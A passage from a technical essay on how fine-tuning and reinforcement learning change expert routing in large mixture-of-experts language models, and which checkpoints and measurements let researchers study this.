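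Changes in the success rate are more informative. On knowledge-work tasks, the share of successful attempts rose from 73.3% to 89.3% during RL, while the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. The model could therefore solve most of these tasks before RL. It may also have been able to solve some of the rest, since a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts at a task has a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row. RL seems mostly to have made existing abilities more reliable, although those abilities could still have come to depend on different experts.

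### More experts and a smaller active share

With the same fine-tuning data, each expert in a sparser model receives fewer tokens on average. If $T$ tokens pass through a layer that selects $k$ of $N$ experts for each token, the average expert receives $Tk/N$ tokens. For a million tokens, this is about 94,000 per expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 62,500 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 15,600 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Small datasets may therefore change the experts less in large models, which would make reuse or rerouting more likely than new specialists. A narrow task could be an exception if most of its tokens go to a few experts.

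The same arithmetic affects how much text researchers need to find a task's experts. In the ESFT experiment, DeepSeek-V2-Lite selected each expert an average of 12,288 times over a 131,072-token sample. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would select each expert an average of only 2,048 times over the same sample, so estimates of how much a task uses each expert would be noisier.

More experts also mean more scores near the selection cutoff, but the effect on routing may be modest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has six times as many experts as DeepSeek-V2-Lite and selects the same number, so its cutoff is higher in the score distribution, where scores are sparser. If the scores follow a bell curve, the same small drift in scores would replace about 40% more of each token's experts in DeepSeek-V4-Pro than in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and about a third more in Kimi K3. Real router scores may not follow a bell curve, but this estimate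 suggests that rerouting can grow much more slowly than the number of experts.

The effect of each replacement depends on how many experts the layer selects. With equal gate weights, replacing one expert changes a sixth of the routed computation in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a sixteenth in Kimi K3. A token could therefore switch more experts in Kimi K3 than in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and still have its output change less.

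Caruzzo and colleagues found that shared experts have a steadying effect, but this effect may be weaker in the newer models. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, two of the eight experts that process each token are shared, compared with one of seven in DeepSeek-V4 and two of 18 in Kimi K3. Large models could therefore be more prone to rerouting, unless their shared experts contribute disproportionately to the output.

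### Different routing rules

In the first three layers of both DeepSeek-V4 models, a fixed hash function chooses each token's experts from the token's identity. Fine-tuning can't change which experts process a token there, so any adaptation must come from the experts themselves, the gate weights or the inputs. These layers could help researchers see how experts change when rerouting is impossible. They would also inflate the average top-k overlap, because their own overlap is always 100%. If the other 40 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an overlap of 47%, the average over all 43 would be 51%.

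The later layers can route each token in more ways than those of some earlier models. Li notes that DeepSeek-V2 restricted each token to experts on a limited number of devices to reduce communication. DeepSeek dropped its remaining restriction of this kind in V4.

DeepSeek-V4 balances load across experts mainly by adjusting a bias for each one, as DeepSeek-V3 did. In pretraining, DeepSeek also used a small balancing loss within each sequence (weight 0.0001). This should put less pressure on a task's tokens to spread across experts than the stronger load-balancing losses in many research models. But the bias adjustments can also reroute tokens if they continue during post-training. At the pretraining rate of 0.001 per step, 100 adjustments in the same direction would move a bias by 0.1, which could change which expert is selected when two have similar scores.

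Of the research models, Moonlight is the closest match, since it also uses adjustable biases, but it doesn't behave like the others. Pulling the router towards its old choices greatly improved Moonlight's scores but barely affected Qwen3's. Lee and colleagues point out that Moonlight and DeepSeek-V2-Lite have the same number and size of experts but score them differently, so matching those two features isn't enough to predict how a larger model will respond.

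DeepSeek also saw sudden jumps in the training loss when it trained these larger models. The jumps consistently coincided with extreme values in the MoE layers, which routing seemed to make worse. To fix this, DeepSeek temporarily used an earlier version of the weights to choose experts, then returned to ordinary training. As in routing replay, the current experts processed tokens that an older model had assigned to them. This worked in pretraining, but DeepSeek says it doesn't yet fully understand why. A small fine-tuning experiment might not run into this instability.

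### Longer training on more varied data

The K2-Horizon team used 330 billion tokens for SFT of their largest model. Lee and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples five times each. If those examples averaged 2,000 tokens, they used 200 million tokens, and K2-Horizon used about 1,650 times as many. An average routed expert would have processed about 14 billion tokens in the K2-Horizon run and 19 million in Moonlight. At K2-Horizon's scale, experts have far more opportunity to learn new functions, even though the larger model selects a smaller share of them for each token.

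RL in large models can involve fewer updates than in some studies of smaller models. K2-Horizon's search specialist trained for 40 steps and its tool-use specialist for 100, but each step used about 2,000 attempts, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long. If routes drift a little with every update, 40 large updates could cause less drift than several hundred small ones. The large updates could also move routes more consistently, since each averages over more data.

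The final model may not keep the routes that its specialists learned. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models with SFT and RL, then trained one student model to match their output probabilities on text the student had written. That objective rewards the student for matching the specialists' outputs, whichever experts it uses. The routing changes that studies find during RL may therefore be mostly absent from the released model. Merging weights, as the K2-Horizon team did, carries over more of the specialists' internal changes.

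Training on many tasks at once could favour either reuse or rerouting. Suppose an expert serves both mathematics and law. If the model trains only on mathematics, that expert can get worse at law because no law examples penalise the change. Including law in the training data penalises such changes, which protects the expert's old function. But the conflict between the two subjects can also train the router to send them to different experts. Researchers need to measure routing separately for each subject to distinguish these outcomes, because an average over mixed text could hide opposite changes.

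The end of pretraining is also becoming less clear. Before its RL stage, K2-Horizon's largest model went through "mid-training" on about 1.9 trillion tokens, which included reasoning, instructions and records of AI agents using tools. A comparison that starts after mid-training would miss any experts that had already adapted to such data.

### What researchers can measure now

Researchers can now study how post-training changes routing in large models as well as small ones. *Kimi K2* (2025) announced the release of the base and post-trained versions of a trillion-parameter model, which can be compared directly. The K2-Horizon team released 68 checkpoints of their 375-billion-parameter model, covering every stage of training. Researchers could run the same text through these checkpoints to work out whether most of the rerouting happens in mid-training, RL or the final SFT.

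Recording the routes is practical at this scale. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports measurements of the vectors that carry information between layers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, taken at two points in each layer (86 in total) on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The study did not concern the choice of experts, but the same text would produce only about 126 million expert choices in the 40 layers with a learned router, which would take up 126 megabytes at one byte per choice.

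Researchers could then run the missing experiment described earlier at trillion-parameter scale by making the post-trained model use the base model's routes, although post-training would have changed attention as well as the experts. They could save the base model's routes before loading the post-trained model, so they wouldn't need to hold both models in memory at once.

Number formats complicate such comparisons in the newest models. Post-training adapted DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 to a four-bit format for expert weights, in which neighbouring nonzero values differ by at least a third. Rounding would usually erase a 0.1% change in a weight. It also changes the experts' outputs, which can alter routes in later layers without any new learning. A fair comparison would round the base model's experts in the same way before recording its routes.

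The smaller K2-Horizon models could help test whether findings from dense models carry over to MoE models. The team pretrained a 36-billion-parameter MoE model, which uses about 4 billion parameters per token, on the same 22 trillion tokens as two dense models. One dense control has 32 billion parameters, close to the MoE model's total, and the other has 3.7 billion, close to the number it uses per token. Researchers could fine-tune all three on the same data, then compare how much their circuits change or whether narrow training causes broad misbehaviour.

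The MoE model also has experts inside its attention layers, which complicates the comparison. Each token uses four of 64 "value experts" that affect what information attention passes on. After fine-tuning, an attention head could therefore keep its position and weights but receive different value experts. The circuit studies in dense models assumed that every head runs in full on every token. That isn't true here, so researchers would also have to track routing within attention.

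### What only developers can measure

For closed models, only the developers and people they give access to can record which experts process a token. They could publish useful results without releasing the weights, such as how much each layer's top-k expert selections overlap before and after post-training, or how much accuracy the post-trained model loses when it is forced to use the old routes.

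Even for open-weight models, some tests need more than the final weights. DeepSeek, for example, could check whether its student model and its mathematics teacher send mathematics to the same experts. It could also repeat post-training with the data in a different order, as in the earlier test for new specialists. Outside researchers can repeat post-training on a 7-billion-parameter model, but few could afford to repeat hundreds of billions of tokens of training on a model with more than a trillion parameters.
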